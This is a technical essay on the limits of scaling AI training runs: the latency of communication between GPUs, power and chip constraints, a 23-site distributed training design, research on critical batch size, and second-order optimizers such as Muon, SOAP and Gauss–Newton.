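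*Dion3* (2026) also suggests that software causes much of the delay. In its tests, an exchange in which each of four H100s sends different data to every other took at least 25 microseconds, and the host processor spent 15 to 17 of those issuing the command. Quoted bandwidths can also mislead, because the links in the same tests did not reach 80 to 90 percent of their peak until each carried 16 to 32 megabytes at a time, and training runs near the latency wall would send much smaller messages.

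The faster all-reduce raises the limits on training only modestly. In Epoch AI's second estimate of the latency wall, shortening the all-reduce from 9.2 microseconds to 2.37 would cut the total time for each multiplication from 13.7 microseconds to 6.9. Halving this time makes the wall four times as high. In the first estimate, which allowed only 9 microseconds in total, the wall rises by a factor of 1.7.

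Most large runs would also have to communicate between racks, which Shen and colleagues did not test. In Epoch AI's formula, each doubling of the number of servers adds about 10 microseconds to an all-reduce. In its example, 2,000 GPUs work on the same layer, and each all-reduce spans 16 servers and takes about 50 microseconds. With racks of 72 GPUs, the same all-reduce would span about five racks, but the formula still gives about 42 microseconds. Other software might be faster. Epoch AI mentions that Meta wrote its own version of NCCL for Llama 3.1 and claims that it can save tens of microseconds.

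Current hardware has therefore moved closer to the high-bandwidth scenario, at least for groups of 72 GPUs, but it is still far from the low-latency one. A tenfold cut in latency would leave 0.9 microseconds for a multiplication and the exchange that follows it. On a GB200, the exchange alone takes more than 2 microseconds, even with almost perfect software. Without that cut, training runs cannot reach the limits of 10³¹ FLOP and more in the table, however fast the links become.

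### Which limit comes first

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though there may well have been larger ones since. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. If growth continued at that rate from Grok 4, the largest runs would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2027, 2 × 10²⁹ in the spring of 2029, and the latency wall, at 2 × 10³¹, early in 2032.

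No single site can yet support a run of this size. The largest data center in Epoch AI's records, at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the computing capacity of 700,000 H100s. If a developer used all of it for three months at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, the run would total about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a tenth of the H100's utilization limit.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of the main constraints would allow by 2030:

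| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI expects power to run short first and chips second. It estimates that the largest feasible training run would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and need about 6 gigawatts, even after allowing for more efficient chips, 8-bit arithmetic and longer runs. Data is the most uncertain constraint. The indexed web contains roughly 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and higher estimates depend on using images and video and on reusing data.

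The power and chip estimates assume that one developer can use about a quarter of the total supply for its largest run. That share looks high so far. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, including compute for research and serving users as well as training. The leading developers' share is growing, but if it stayed at this level, the power and chip limits would be less than half as high as estimated.

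Money and chip supply are constraints too. At 2024 rental prices, 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would therefore have cost over $200 billion, and a run of 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, the limit with both hardware improvements, would have cost over $50 trillion. Prices per FLOP will fall, but finishing a run of 10³⁰ FLOP in three months would also take about 130 million H100s at full speed. Epoch AI's median projection is that the equivalent of 100 million H100s will be available to a single run in 2030.

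Investors may also want to see returns from one generation of data centers before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing capacity adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Buying GPUs takes about half a year, building a data center one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. At OpenAI's recent growth rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but with these delays, closer to 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold annually for another year or two, as developers shift more of their chips to training. By Epoch AI's count, longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. That source of growth is also running out.

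On this evidence, the latency wall is unlikely to be the first obstacle. In most of these estimates, data movement would become a problem for ordinary H100 servers before power or chips did. For NVL72 racks, the utilization limit is at about the size of the largest run that Epoch AI expects power and chips to allow in 2030. Runs above that limit would make the power shortage worse, because a cluster at half the utilization needs twice as many chips, and much more electricity, to do the same work in the same time.

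### A ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Developers can get around a shortage of power in one place by spreading a training run over several sites. The delays between distant data centers are manageable, even over millions of steps. Epoch AI considered a fibre loop of 11,000 kilometres around the United States. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around it, and each update needs two trips, so about 240 million updates fit into 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, although this estimate leaves out the time to transfer the data.

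Epoch AI has since worked out a more concrete design that uses 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A developer would build a data center near each plant and connect the data centers with a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. Together they would have 10 gigawatts of power and about 51,000 GB200 NVL72 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30 percent utilization, they could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, in about 100 days.

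The model in the example is sparse, and each token uses 4 trillion of its 72 trillion parameters. It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, four times the text on the indexed web. The sites use data parallelism and combine their gradients before every update, so the algorithm is the same as in a single data center.

Epoch AI sets the batch size at 1.1 billion tokens, which gives about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. It aims to keep the exchange of gradients between sites from adding more than 5 percent to each step, or about a quarter of a second. Signals take 24 milliseconds to go around the ring. The gradients total about 1.1 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), which links of 6 petabits per second can transfer in about 190 milliseconds. The whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds and lengthen the run by at most five days. The delay would be shorter if the sites started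 sending gradients before the backward pass was complete.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but the fibre and switches to carry it would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the racks.

Nobody has trained a model this way at anything like this scale. The nearest precedents that Epoch AI cites are Gemini 2.5, which Google trained across several nearby buildings, and an NVIDIA test with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. The design also depends on the chips within each site working together efficiently, which is the problem that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer large single sites as long as they can get the power, because a network of sites has more points of failure and requires more complicated engineering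 and many separate permits.

The batch size is the weakest part of the plan. Epoch AI extrapolated it from experiments on much smaller models, and it is about 17 times DeepSeek-V3's largest training batch, which was 63 million tokens. With 63-million-token batches, the run would need about 32 million steps and have only 0.27 seconds for each. The exchange between sites would take almost as long as the computation, and if the two did not overlap, the run would last about 180 days instead of 100. More fibre could shorten the exchange, but not below the 24 milliseconds a signal needs to travel around the ring.

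## Experiments on how large a batch can usefully be

The 2024 limits depend more on the batch size than on any other input, and Epoch AI's plan for 23 sites needs batches of 1.1 billion tokens. Whether batches that large would be useful depends on the critical batch size. Researchers have estimated it from the noise in the gradients and by training the same model many times with different batch sizes.

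### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish and colleagues proposed the first method at OpenAI in 2018. Suppose the optimizer moves the weights a short distance down the slope that one batch indicates. If G is the true gradient, B the batch size and ε the learning rate, which sets the length of the move, the loss falls on average by

ε|G|² − ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

The first term is the gain from going downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, which occurs because the slope changes along the way. H, the Hessian, describes how it changes, and Σ describes how much the gradients of individual examples vary. This variation makes overshooting worse, but less so with a larger batch. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the improvement from one step is

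ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B),

where ΔL_max is the improvement with a noise-free gradient. B_noise, the gradient noise scale, equals tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG. If it is 1 million tokens, a batch of 100,000 achieves 9 percent of the maximum improvement, a batch of 1 million achieves 50 percent, and a batch of 10 million achieves 91 percent. The first tenfold increase in the batch makes each step more than five times as good, while the second doesn't even double the improvement.

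The formula also explains why larger batches become useful as a model improves. As training progresses, the average gradient shrinks while much of the variation between passages of text remains, so the noise scale rises.

Computing H for a large model would take too much computation. McCandlish and colleagues therefore assumed that the loss curves equally in all directions, which reduces the noise scale to tr(Σ)/|G|², the variance of the individual gradients divided by the squared length of their average. Developers can estimate this ratio during training with little extra computation, and OpenAI's report on GPT-3 mentions it.

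The theory also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most developers of language models use Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the size of each weight's update based on its past gradients. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill and colleagues tested whether the estimate still works. For the OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller than the critical batch size they measured directly. For the larger model, the two also changed differently during training.

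This weakens the 2024 baseline, because its sixth-root rule comes from the same theory. Direct measurements are a better guide.

### Training the same model with different batches

The most thorough measurements come from *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, the study behind the Kempner Institute's post. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They first trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, using a small batch of 256 sequences of 512 tokens each, and took the resulting loss as the target. They then counted the steps the same model needed to reach that loss with other batch sizes, from 64 to 16,384 sequences (about 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens).

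Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so they have to fix its length in advance. Because this experiment was meant to measure the length, the researchers kept the learning rate constant after an initial warmup and evaluated a running average of the weights, which smooths out noise much as a falling learning rate does. In their comparisons, this worked about as well as the usual schedules, especially with large batches. They also tuned the optimizer's settings for each batch size, since a badly tuned large batch would look less useful than it is.

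They define the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20 percent more steps than under perfect scaling, where doubling the batch halves the steps. A run at the critical size therefore processes 20 percent more tokens than a small-batch run that reaches the same final loss.

This is stricter than McCandlish and colleagues' definition, under which a run at the critical size uses twice the minimum number of tokens. The difference is considerable. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the fitted curve is

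steps = 3,897 + 22.2 billion / batch size in tokens.

The critical batch size is about 1.3 million tokens under the 20 percent definition and 5.7 million under the older one. Moving from the smaller batch to the larger would cut the run from about 21,000 steps to 7,800, but increase the compute by about 60 percent. A developer who is short of time rather than chips might well accept the extra compute.

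### More data, not more parameters

When Zhang and colleagues increased model size and data together, the critical batch size grew as the number of tokens to the power 0.47, so ten times the data allowed a batch about three times as large. They then varied model size and data separately.

In one experiment, they trained models of different sizes on the same 3.07 billion tokens. The critical batch size grew only as the number of parameters to the power 0.087, so a model eight times as large could use a batch only about 20 percent larger. In the other, they kept the model at 302 million parameters and varied the data from about a quarter of the usual amount to four times as much. The critical batch size rose about as much as it had when the model and the data grew together, so that increase comes almost entirely from the longer training.

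Developers who train small models on many tokens can therefore use larger batches, which recovers part of the time lost to the extra steps.

The model's shape made no visible difference. The researchers enlarged a 151-million-parameter model to 604 million parameters in two ways, by doubling its width and by increasing its depth from 12 layers to 48, and the two curves of steps against batch size overlapped. The deeper model has a much longer serial chain, however, because it needs four times as many successive multiplications per step. Sequence length also had little effect on the curve, at least between 512 and 4,096 tokens.

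Theory partly supports these findings. As a network becomes very wide, its behaviour during training approaches a limit that doesn't depend on width, so its critical batch size should also stop depending on width beyond some point. To study the effect of data, Zhang and colleagues analysed linear regression, a much simpler problem. They found that the critical size grows as a power of the amount of data when noise is the main source of error, and otherwise doesn't grow. This makes growth plausible for language models, but the exponent of 0.47 comes only from the experiments.

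The published formula needs a correction. The paper gives it as 22.91 × D^0.47 and describes D, the amount of training data, as being in billions of tokens. The paper's own forecasts only come out if D is in millions of tokens and the batch is in sequences of 512 tokens. For 30 billion tokens, for example, it forecasts a critical size of 2,833 sequences, or 1.45 million tokens. With both quantities in tokens, the law becomes

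critical batch size = 17.75 × D^0.47,

which is the form Epoch AI uses. The two versions are the same law.

### Increasing the batch during a run

Zhang and colleagues looked for the best single batch size for a whole run, while Merrill and colleagues measured how the critical batch size changes during a run. They made several copies of a partly trained OLMo model and trained each for another 2 billion tokens with a different batch size. The critical batch size was the largest one whose final loss was within 0.01 of the loss reached with smaller batches. This method takes much less compute than training many models from the start.

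For both OLMo models, the critical size levelled off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. For a run of about 600 billion tokens, the 0.47 law gives only 6 million. The two figures measure different things, because the law describes an entire run, including the early phase when large batches waste data. The tolerance of 0.01 was also arbitrary. The short test could make the critical size look too small, since 2 billion tokens are only about 120 steps at a batch size of 17 million, which leaves the largest batches little time to recover from the change.

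The researchers then used these measurements to plan a new run of the 1-billion-parameter model. It started with batches of 4.2 million tokens, doubled them after 168 billion tokens and doubled them again after 503 billion. They called this batch-size warmup. For comparison, they trained one model with the small batch throughout and another with the large one. All three trained on 608 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero.

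| Batch size | Steps saved | Loss before the final phase | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million tokens throughout | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| Growing from 4.2 to 16.8 million | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| 16.8 million tokens throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

Batch-size warmup saved 43 percent of the steps and gave a slightly lower loss than either fixed batch size. But on a set of question-answering tasks, the small-batch model assigned the highest probability to the correct answers, and the warmup model came second.

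Merrill and colleagues recommend warmup because it saves steps without making the loss worse. The run that used the large batch throughout is at least as interesting for a developer limited by serial steps. It needed a quarter as many steps as the small-batch run and fewer than half as many as the warmup run, and its final loss was only 0.002 higher than the small-batch run's. That difference could be chance, because the researchers trained each version only once. However, the large-batch model did worst on the question-answering tasks.

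The plateau's implications for longer runs are less clear. Merrill and colleagues tried to derive a law for whole runs from their measurements, assuming that the best fixed batch is the average of the critical size over the run. If the critical size keeps growing as the square root of the tokens processed so far, the average is two thirds of the final value and also grows as the square root of the data, which would agree closely with the 0.47 law. If the critical size grows only logarithmically, so does the average, and a run with a thousand times the data could use only a moderately larger batch. Merrill and colleagues conclude that their data don't settle whether the growth is square-root or logarithmic.

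### The batch size with the lowest loss

The critical batch size differs from the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens. A developer with plenty of time would choose the batch with the lowest loss, but one who has to finish sooner would use a larger batch, up to the critical size or beyond, and accept some waste.

In McCandlish and colleagues' theory, the batch with the lowest loss is simply the smallest possible one. A run that reaches a given loss needs

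tokens = minimum tokens + batch size × minimum steps,

so every increase in the batch costs extra tokens. In practice, very small batches do worse than moderate ones. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters at a constant learning rate, using batches of up to 7.5 million tokens. At first, smaller batches reached a given loss with fewer tokens. As the loss fell, the curves crossed and larger batches became more economical.

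Their explanation is that at a constant learning rate, the noise from a small batch eventually cancels the progress each step makes. In their approximation, the loss can keep falling only while the batch is larger than half the learning rate times the noise scale. The noise scale rises during training, so this minimum batch size rises too, as does the batch size that needs the fewest tokens.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the older theory of critical batch size fails for the long phase of constant learning rate that many developers now use. The conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who also kept the learning rate constant, may be smaller than it looks. Averaging the weights removes much of the noise that causes the problem, and the formula implies that a lower learning rate would reduce the minimum batch size. Zhou and colleagues couldn't test the effect of a lower learning rate because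 they fitted their curves at only one.

They also tested a growing batch on a dense and a sparse model from the Qwen3 family, raising it every 125 billion tokens from 2 million tokens to 4, 5 and then 6 million. Both models reached a lower loss than with a fixed batch of 4 million and scored better on two general-knowledge tests. But over 500 billion tokens, this schedule takes about 140,000 steps, compared with 125,000 for the fixed batch, so unlike the schedule in the OLMo experiment, it did not shorten the serial chain.

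The two studies also disagree about the learning rate. Merrill and colleagues raised it by a factor of √2 whenever they doubled the batch, in line with a theory of how Adam behaves. Zhou and colleagues found that doing so brought no improvement, because the higher rate added back the noise that the larger batch had removed. The benefit of their schedule also nearly vanished when they reduced weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, from 0.1 to 0.01. A developer therefore can't assume that a schedule that works with some settings will work with others.

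### Rules for larger runs

In the 2024 simulation, DeepSeek's rule for batch size raised the H100's utilization limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The rule gives the batch size with the lowest loss as 0.292 × C^0.327 tokens, where C is the training compute in FLOP. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, this is about 14 million tokens, more than three times the 4 million used as the starting point for the 2024 extrapolation.

Using this rule for a latency limit is reasonable, since the critical size can't be smaller than the size with the lowest loss. If the rule were correct, developers could use batches at least as large as it predicts. But other researchers have found different rules. Li and colleagues (2025) fitted one, the Step Law, to about 3,000 training runs that took nearly a million GPU-hours. Bergsma and colleagues (2025) derived another in *Power Lines*, which also connects batch size with weight decay.

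Schaipp reanalysed the runs of Li and colleagues with a formula that treats batch size and the number of steps separately:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of steps, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. A larger batch reduces one source of error and more steps reduce another. With a fixed number of tokens, M × K is fixed, so the best batch balances the two. The formula reproduces the finding that the critical size depends on data and hardly at all on model size. It also gives almost the same rule for the lowest-loss batch as the Step Law. That is not independent confirmation, because both use the same runs, but a second collection of training runs gave a fairly similar, slightly steeper rule.

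The rules give similar results at the scale of existing experiments but very different results at larger scales. The table applies each rule to a run of 1 trillion tokens and to one of 8 quadrillion, the number Epoch AI's 400-trillion-parameter model at the latency wall would need. Bergsma and colleagues' rule depends on the sequence length, here assumed to be 2,048 tokens.

| Rule | What it describes | Batch size in tokens | For 1 trillion tokens | For 8 quadrillion tokens |
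|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Critical size | 17.75 × D^0.47 | 7.7 million | 530 million |
| DeepSeek | Lowest loss | 0.086 × D^0.688 | 16 million | 7.5 billion |
| Li and colleagues | Lowest loss | 0.58 × D^0.571 | 4.1 million | 700 million |
| Schaipp | Lowest loss | 0.667 × D^0.566 | 4.1 million | 670 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Lowest loss | 63 × D^0.383 | 2.5 million | 77 million |

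The four rules for the batch size that gives the lowest loss differ by a factor of six at a trillion tokens and almost a hundred at 8 quadrillion. At 8 quadrillion, three of them give a batch larger than the critical size from the 0.47 law. By definition, the batch with the lowest loss can't be larger than the critical size, so at least some of the rules must fail before that point.

Bergsma and colleagues also studied the critical batch size. Merrill and colleagues report that under their law, as under the 0.47 law, the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data and depends little on model size. The studies therefore agree more closely on the critical batch size than on the batch size that gives the lowest loss.

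Small changes in the data can change the fitted exponent considerably. Schaipp fitted a rule directly to the best batch sizes in all of Li and colleagues' runs and got an exponent of 0.584. Leaving out the longest runs for each model size lowered it to 0.468. For a training run of 8 quadrillion tokens, the first fit gives a best batch size of 910 million tokens and the second gives 170 million.

Zhang and colleagues also give laws for 10 and 50 percent overhead, with exponents of 0.48 and 0.44. Their formulas have a similar problem, because at 8 quadrillion tokens the 50 percent law gives a smaller batch than the 20 percent law, even though accepting more overhead always allows a larger batch.

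### What the measurements imply for the two limits

With batches of 530 million tokens, training on 8 quadrillion tokens takes about 15 million steps. At 4.3 milliseconds per step, the minimum in Epoch AI's first estimate, the unavoidable latency is about 18 hours instead of three months. A run at the critical batch size needs 20 percent more steps to match the small-batch loss, so a better estimate is 18 million steps and 22 hours.

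Under the law, the batch grows more slowly than the data, so longer runs would still need more steps and the latency wall would remain. But with 120 layers, the wall would move to around 10³⁹ FLOP, far beyond any run developers could plan.

The effect on the utilization limit is smaller but more relevant. A developer would need batches of about 340 million tokens to reach the 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP that Epoch AI's simulation gave with this law.

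These figures extrapolate the law far beyond the experiments behind it. Zhang and colleagues' largest dataset for a compute-optimal run had 24.6 billion tokens, so a run of 8 quadrillion is about 325,000 times longer. A batch of 530 million tokens is more than 60 times the largest they tried and about 400 times the largest critical batch size they measured. They also trained on each token only once, but a run this long would probably have to repeat data, which may lower the best batch size.

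The latency wall would move even if the critical batch size grew much more slowly. If it grew only as the cube root of the data beyond the largest experiment, the batch for 8 quadrillion tokens would be about 93 million tokens, and latency would take up about five days. If the batch never exceeded the OLMo plateau of 17 million tokens, latency would take up about 24 days. Even that plateau would allow a run far larger than anyone expects to be possible by 2030.

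The utilization limit is more sensitive. At 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the batch is 27 million tokens in the 2024 baseline and about 105 million under the 0.47 law. If the OLMo plateau still held at that scale, the batch would be smaller than in the baseline, and utilization on H100s would start to fall somewhat before 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A developer can't tell from the experiments so far which case applies, because a compute-optimal run of this size has about 260 trillion tokens, some 10,000 times as many as the largest run behind the 0.47 law.

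The critical batch size is even less certain for sparse models. The plan for 23 sites trains a sparse model on 2 quadrillion tokens, for which the 0.47 law gives a critical batch size of about 280 million tokens. The model has 18 times as many parameters as each token uses. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline multiplies the batch size of a sparse model by the square root of this ratio, which gives about 1.2 billion tokens, close to the plan's 1.1 billion. But Zhang and colleagues and Merrill and colleagues measured only dense models, and Zhou and colleagues trained their sparse model with batches of at most 6 million tokens.

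## Optimizers that need fewer, larger steps

A run needs a minimum number of steps, however large the batch. For Zhang and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter model, the fitted curve levels off at about 3,900 steps. Even when a very large batch makes the gradient almost exact, the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes) still limits how far the optimizer can safely move in one step. An optimizer that makes better use of curvature could lower the minimum.

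### Why an exact gradient is not enough

Take a model with only two weights, x and y, and the loss

½(100x² + y²).

The loss 50x² + y²/2, with weights x and y, forms a long, narrow valley that is steep in the x direction and much flatter in the y direction. Its gradient is 100x in the x direction and y in the y direction. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate ε, so each step multiplies x by 1 − 100ε and y by 1 − ε. If ε is above 0.02, each step overshoots the minimum in x and lands farther away than it started. ε must therefore stay below 0.02, so y shrinks by less than 2 percent per step. With the best setting, ε = 2/101, both weights need about 230 steps to shrink to a hundredth of their initial size. A larger batch would not help, because the example has no gradient noise.

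The number of steps is roughly proportional to the condition number, which is the steepest curvature divided by the flattest. Here it is 100. If the curvature in the flat direction were 0.1 instead of 1, gradient descent would need about 2,300 steps.

Preconditioning means rescaling the gradient before each step. Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction. In the example this leaves x and y, so a single step with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum. Partial preconditioning, such as dividing by the square root of the curvature, still lowers the condition number to 10 and the number of steps to about 23.

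Preconditioning also amplifies noise. The low learning rate in ordinary gradient descent dampens noise in the flat direction, while the Newton step passes it on in full. The Newton step therefore needs a batch 100 times as large to leave y no noisier than 230 ordinary steps would. It is still a much better choice for a developer who is short of time rather than chips.

In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) analysed a noisy quadratic of this kind with many directions. The model predicted that stronger preconditioning would help mainly with large batches. The researchers then trained real networks with Adam and with K-FAC, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of each layer. Both had much larger critical batch sizes than gradient descent with momentum, which follows a running average of recent gradients.

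### How optimizers estimate curvature

A full description of the curvature has one number for every pair of parameters. For a model with 150 million parameters, that is more than 2 × 10¹⁶ numbers, so practical optimizers use approximations.

Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides the weight's update by the square root of that average. This works well if the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights. But if the valley in the example ran diagonally, both weights would have a curvature of 50.5. Adam would scale their updates equally, and the valley would stay as narrow as before.

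Shampoo also uses correlations between weights. If G is the gradient of a weight matrix, it accumulates GGᵀ in a matrix L, which describes how the rows vary together, and GᵀG in a matrix R, which does the same for the columns. The update is

L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

For a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, L and R contain 200 million numbers, compared with 10¹⁶ for all pairs of weights. SOAP uses the same two matrices to find better coordinates, applies Adam in those coordinates and rotates the result back. In the diagonal valley, it could rotate the axes so that Adam can again treat the steep and flat directions separately.

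Muon stores only the running average of the gradient. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists the matrix's strength in each of a set of independent directions. Muon replaces all these strengths with 1, so the update is UVᵀ, which is equally large in every direction even if the gradient is 100 times stronger in one than in another. Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, known as Newton–Schulz iterations. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Shah, Polloreno and colleagues, 2025) shows that Shampoo and SOAP both reduce to Muon if they use only the current gradient and no running averages.

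All four methods approximate curvature from the gradients. They also treat each weight matrix separately and ignore how a change in one layer affects the curvature in another. Two earlier optimizers for large batches, LARS (2017) and LAMB (2020), mainly rescaled the update of each layer as a whole.

### A loss of 3.25 in 54 steps

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested how few steps a run would need with far better information about curvature. They used the Gauss–Newton matrix, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but leaves out the curvature of the model itself. Unlike the full curvature, it is never negative, so dividing the gradient by it doesn't push the weights toward higher loss.

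They trained models with 45 million and 150 million parameters on C4. Since even the smaller model's Gauss–Newton matrix would be too large to store, they found each update indirectly:

1. They replaced the model with a linear approximation around its current weights, and the loss with a quadratic approximation.
2. They used Muon to look for the weights that minimize this simplified loss.
3. They moved the real model towards those weights, trying five step lengths between a quarter of the distance and the whole of it, and kept the one with the lowest real loss.

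In a layerwise version, they solved a separate problem for each layer with all other layers held fixed, and then combined the results.

In the main comparison, each method trained the 150-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.25, starting from the same briefly trained checkpoint. Each used a batch so large that enlarging it further would barely reduce the number of steps. Full Gauss–Newton needed 54 steps, the layerwise version 78 and SOAP 292. Muon needed about 16 times as many as full Gauss–Newton.

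In another test, each method trained on 3 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount. SOAP did about as well as Gauss–Newton with batches of up to 4 million tokens. With batches of 120 million, Gauss–Newton still reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps. AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, reached a loss of 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million but ended above 4.4 with batches of 120 million.

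If a 5.4-fold reduction in steps compared with SOAP held for large models, and each step took no longer, it would raise the limits on training compute by a factor of about 29 (5.4 squared).

### The steps inside each step

However, each Gauss–Newton step took much longer because Muon solved the simplified problem one small batch at a time. For the larger model, each small batch had 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens, so a full batch of 240 million tokens contained about 1,830 small ones. Each Muon step started from the weights the previous one produced, so the 54 Gauss–Newton steps required about 99,000 Muon steps, one after another.

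The table gives the same calculation for the other methods. The last two columns follow from the batch sizes and step counts in the paper.

| Method | Batch size in tokens | Steps to a loss of 3.25 | Tokens processed | Consecutive steps, including inner ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | 35 billion | about 860 |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion | 292 |
| Layerwise Gauss–Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion | about 71,000 |
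| Full Gauss–Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion | about 99,000 |

Counted this way, full Gauss–Newton has a serial chain about 340 times as long as SOAP's. Each inner step takes at least as long as an ordinary step, because the linear approximation still requires a forward and backward pass through the layers. In the layerwise version, different chips could work on different layers at the same time, but the inner steps for each layer would still have to run one after another.

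Abreu and colleagues point out that their method can perform no better than ordinary Muon with the same small batches, since the inner optimizer does the same thing on an approximation of the model. A developer who has time for 99,000 consecutive steps could therefore just use Muon with batches of 131,000 tokens. The experiment does show that the linear approximation stays useful for a long time, since the optimizer had to renew it only 54 times.

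The researchers say they were measuring a performance limit, not proposing a practical optimizer. They counted steps and did not try to shorten training time. Their GPUs processed each large batch piece by piece, and the Gauss–Newton runs took 15 to 30 days to reach a loss of 3.25, compared with two to three days for Muon. Their estimate of the limit is also provisional. They tuned Gauss–Newton by hand because full searches would have taken too much compute, and they suspect that solving the inner problem more accurately would reduce the step count further.

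### What would make the saving real

A Gauss–Newton update can beat SOAP only if it takes less than about 5.4 times (292/54) as long as a SOAP step. Each inner step could use the whole batch, so that many chips could share the work, and the update could stop after about five inner steps. But the inner problem is a quadratic with steep and flat directions, and with exact gradients its condition number again determines how many steps are needed. Conjugate gradients is a faster method for such problems, and Martens used it to train neural networks in 2010. Abreu and colleagues did not test whether a handful of conjugate-gradient steps would be enough for a language model.

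The other approach is to calculate a good preconditioner directly with a few matrix multiplications, as Muon does with Newton–Schulz iterations. *Cost-free Spectral Estimation for Adaptive Newton–Schulz in Matrix Optimizers* (2026) found that five iterations, adapted to each matrix, were enough for models with up to 1 billion parameters, and that six or eight didn't help further. Each iteration needs three multiplications in a row, so five add 15 to the serial chain. All layers can do this at the same time once their gradients are ready. A model with 120 layers already has a chain of 480 multiplications per step, so Muon lengthens it by only about 3 percent. Splitting a matrix across chips also adds communication.

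The study's most encouraging result for this approach is that the layerwise method took only 1.4 times as many steps as the full method, so most of the gain doesn't depend on curvature between layers. In principle, an optimizer like SOAP with a much better estimate of the curvature within each layer could cut the number of steps from 292 to about 78. Replacing the quadratic approximation with the full loss on the linearized model made almost no difference, so the optimizer wouldn't need more complicated information about the loss. But nobody has yet shown how to estimate the curvature that well without a lot of computation.

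### Muon and SOAP with larger batches

The practical optimizers give smaller savings, but those savings don't come with hidden serial work. Shah and colleagues at Essential AI compared Muon with AdamW on models with 100 million to 4 billion parameters. They trained the 500-million-parameter model at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens. Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens to reach the same loss, and so 10 to 15 percent fewer steps at a given batch size. Its relative advantage stayed constant or grew as the batch grew, even beyond the critical batch size. Larger batches are therefore less wasteful with Muon than with AdamW, but they still eventually become less efficient.

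Which optimizer is best also depends on the batch size. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) trained a small language model on 1.7 billion tokens and tuned five optimizers separately for each batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million Shampoo had the lowest and SOAP the third lowest. Abreu and colleagues found SOAP ahead of Muon at much larger batch sizes, though they didn't test Shampoo. The two rankings are hard to reconcile, and neither reliably predicts which optimizer would be best with batches of hundreds of millions of tokens.

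Dang and colleagues also found direct evidence that steep directions are a large part of the problem. They took a partly trained model and made the batch 16 times as large, which raised the loss compared with keeping the original batch size. They then kept the small-batch updates in only the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. Over most of the run, this removed between 35 and 59.5 percent of the extra loss, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3 percent. The effect disappeared near the end of training, when the learning rate was falling.

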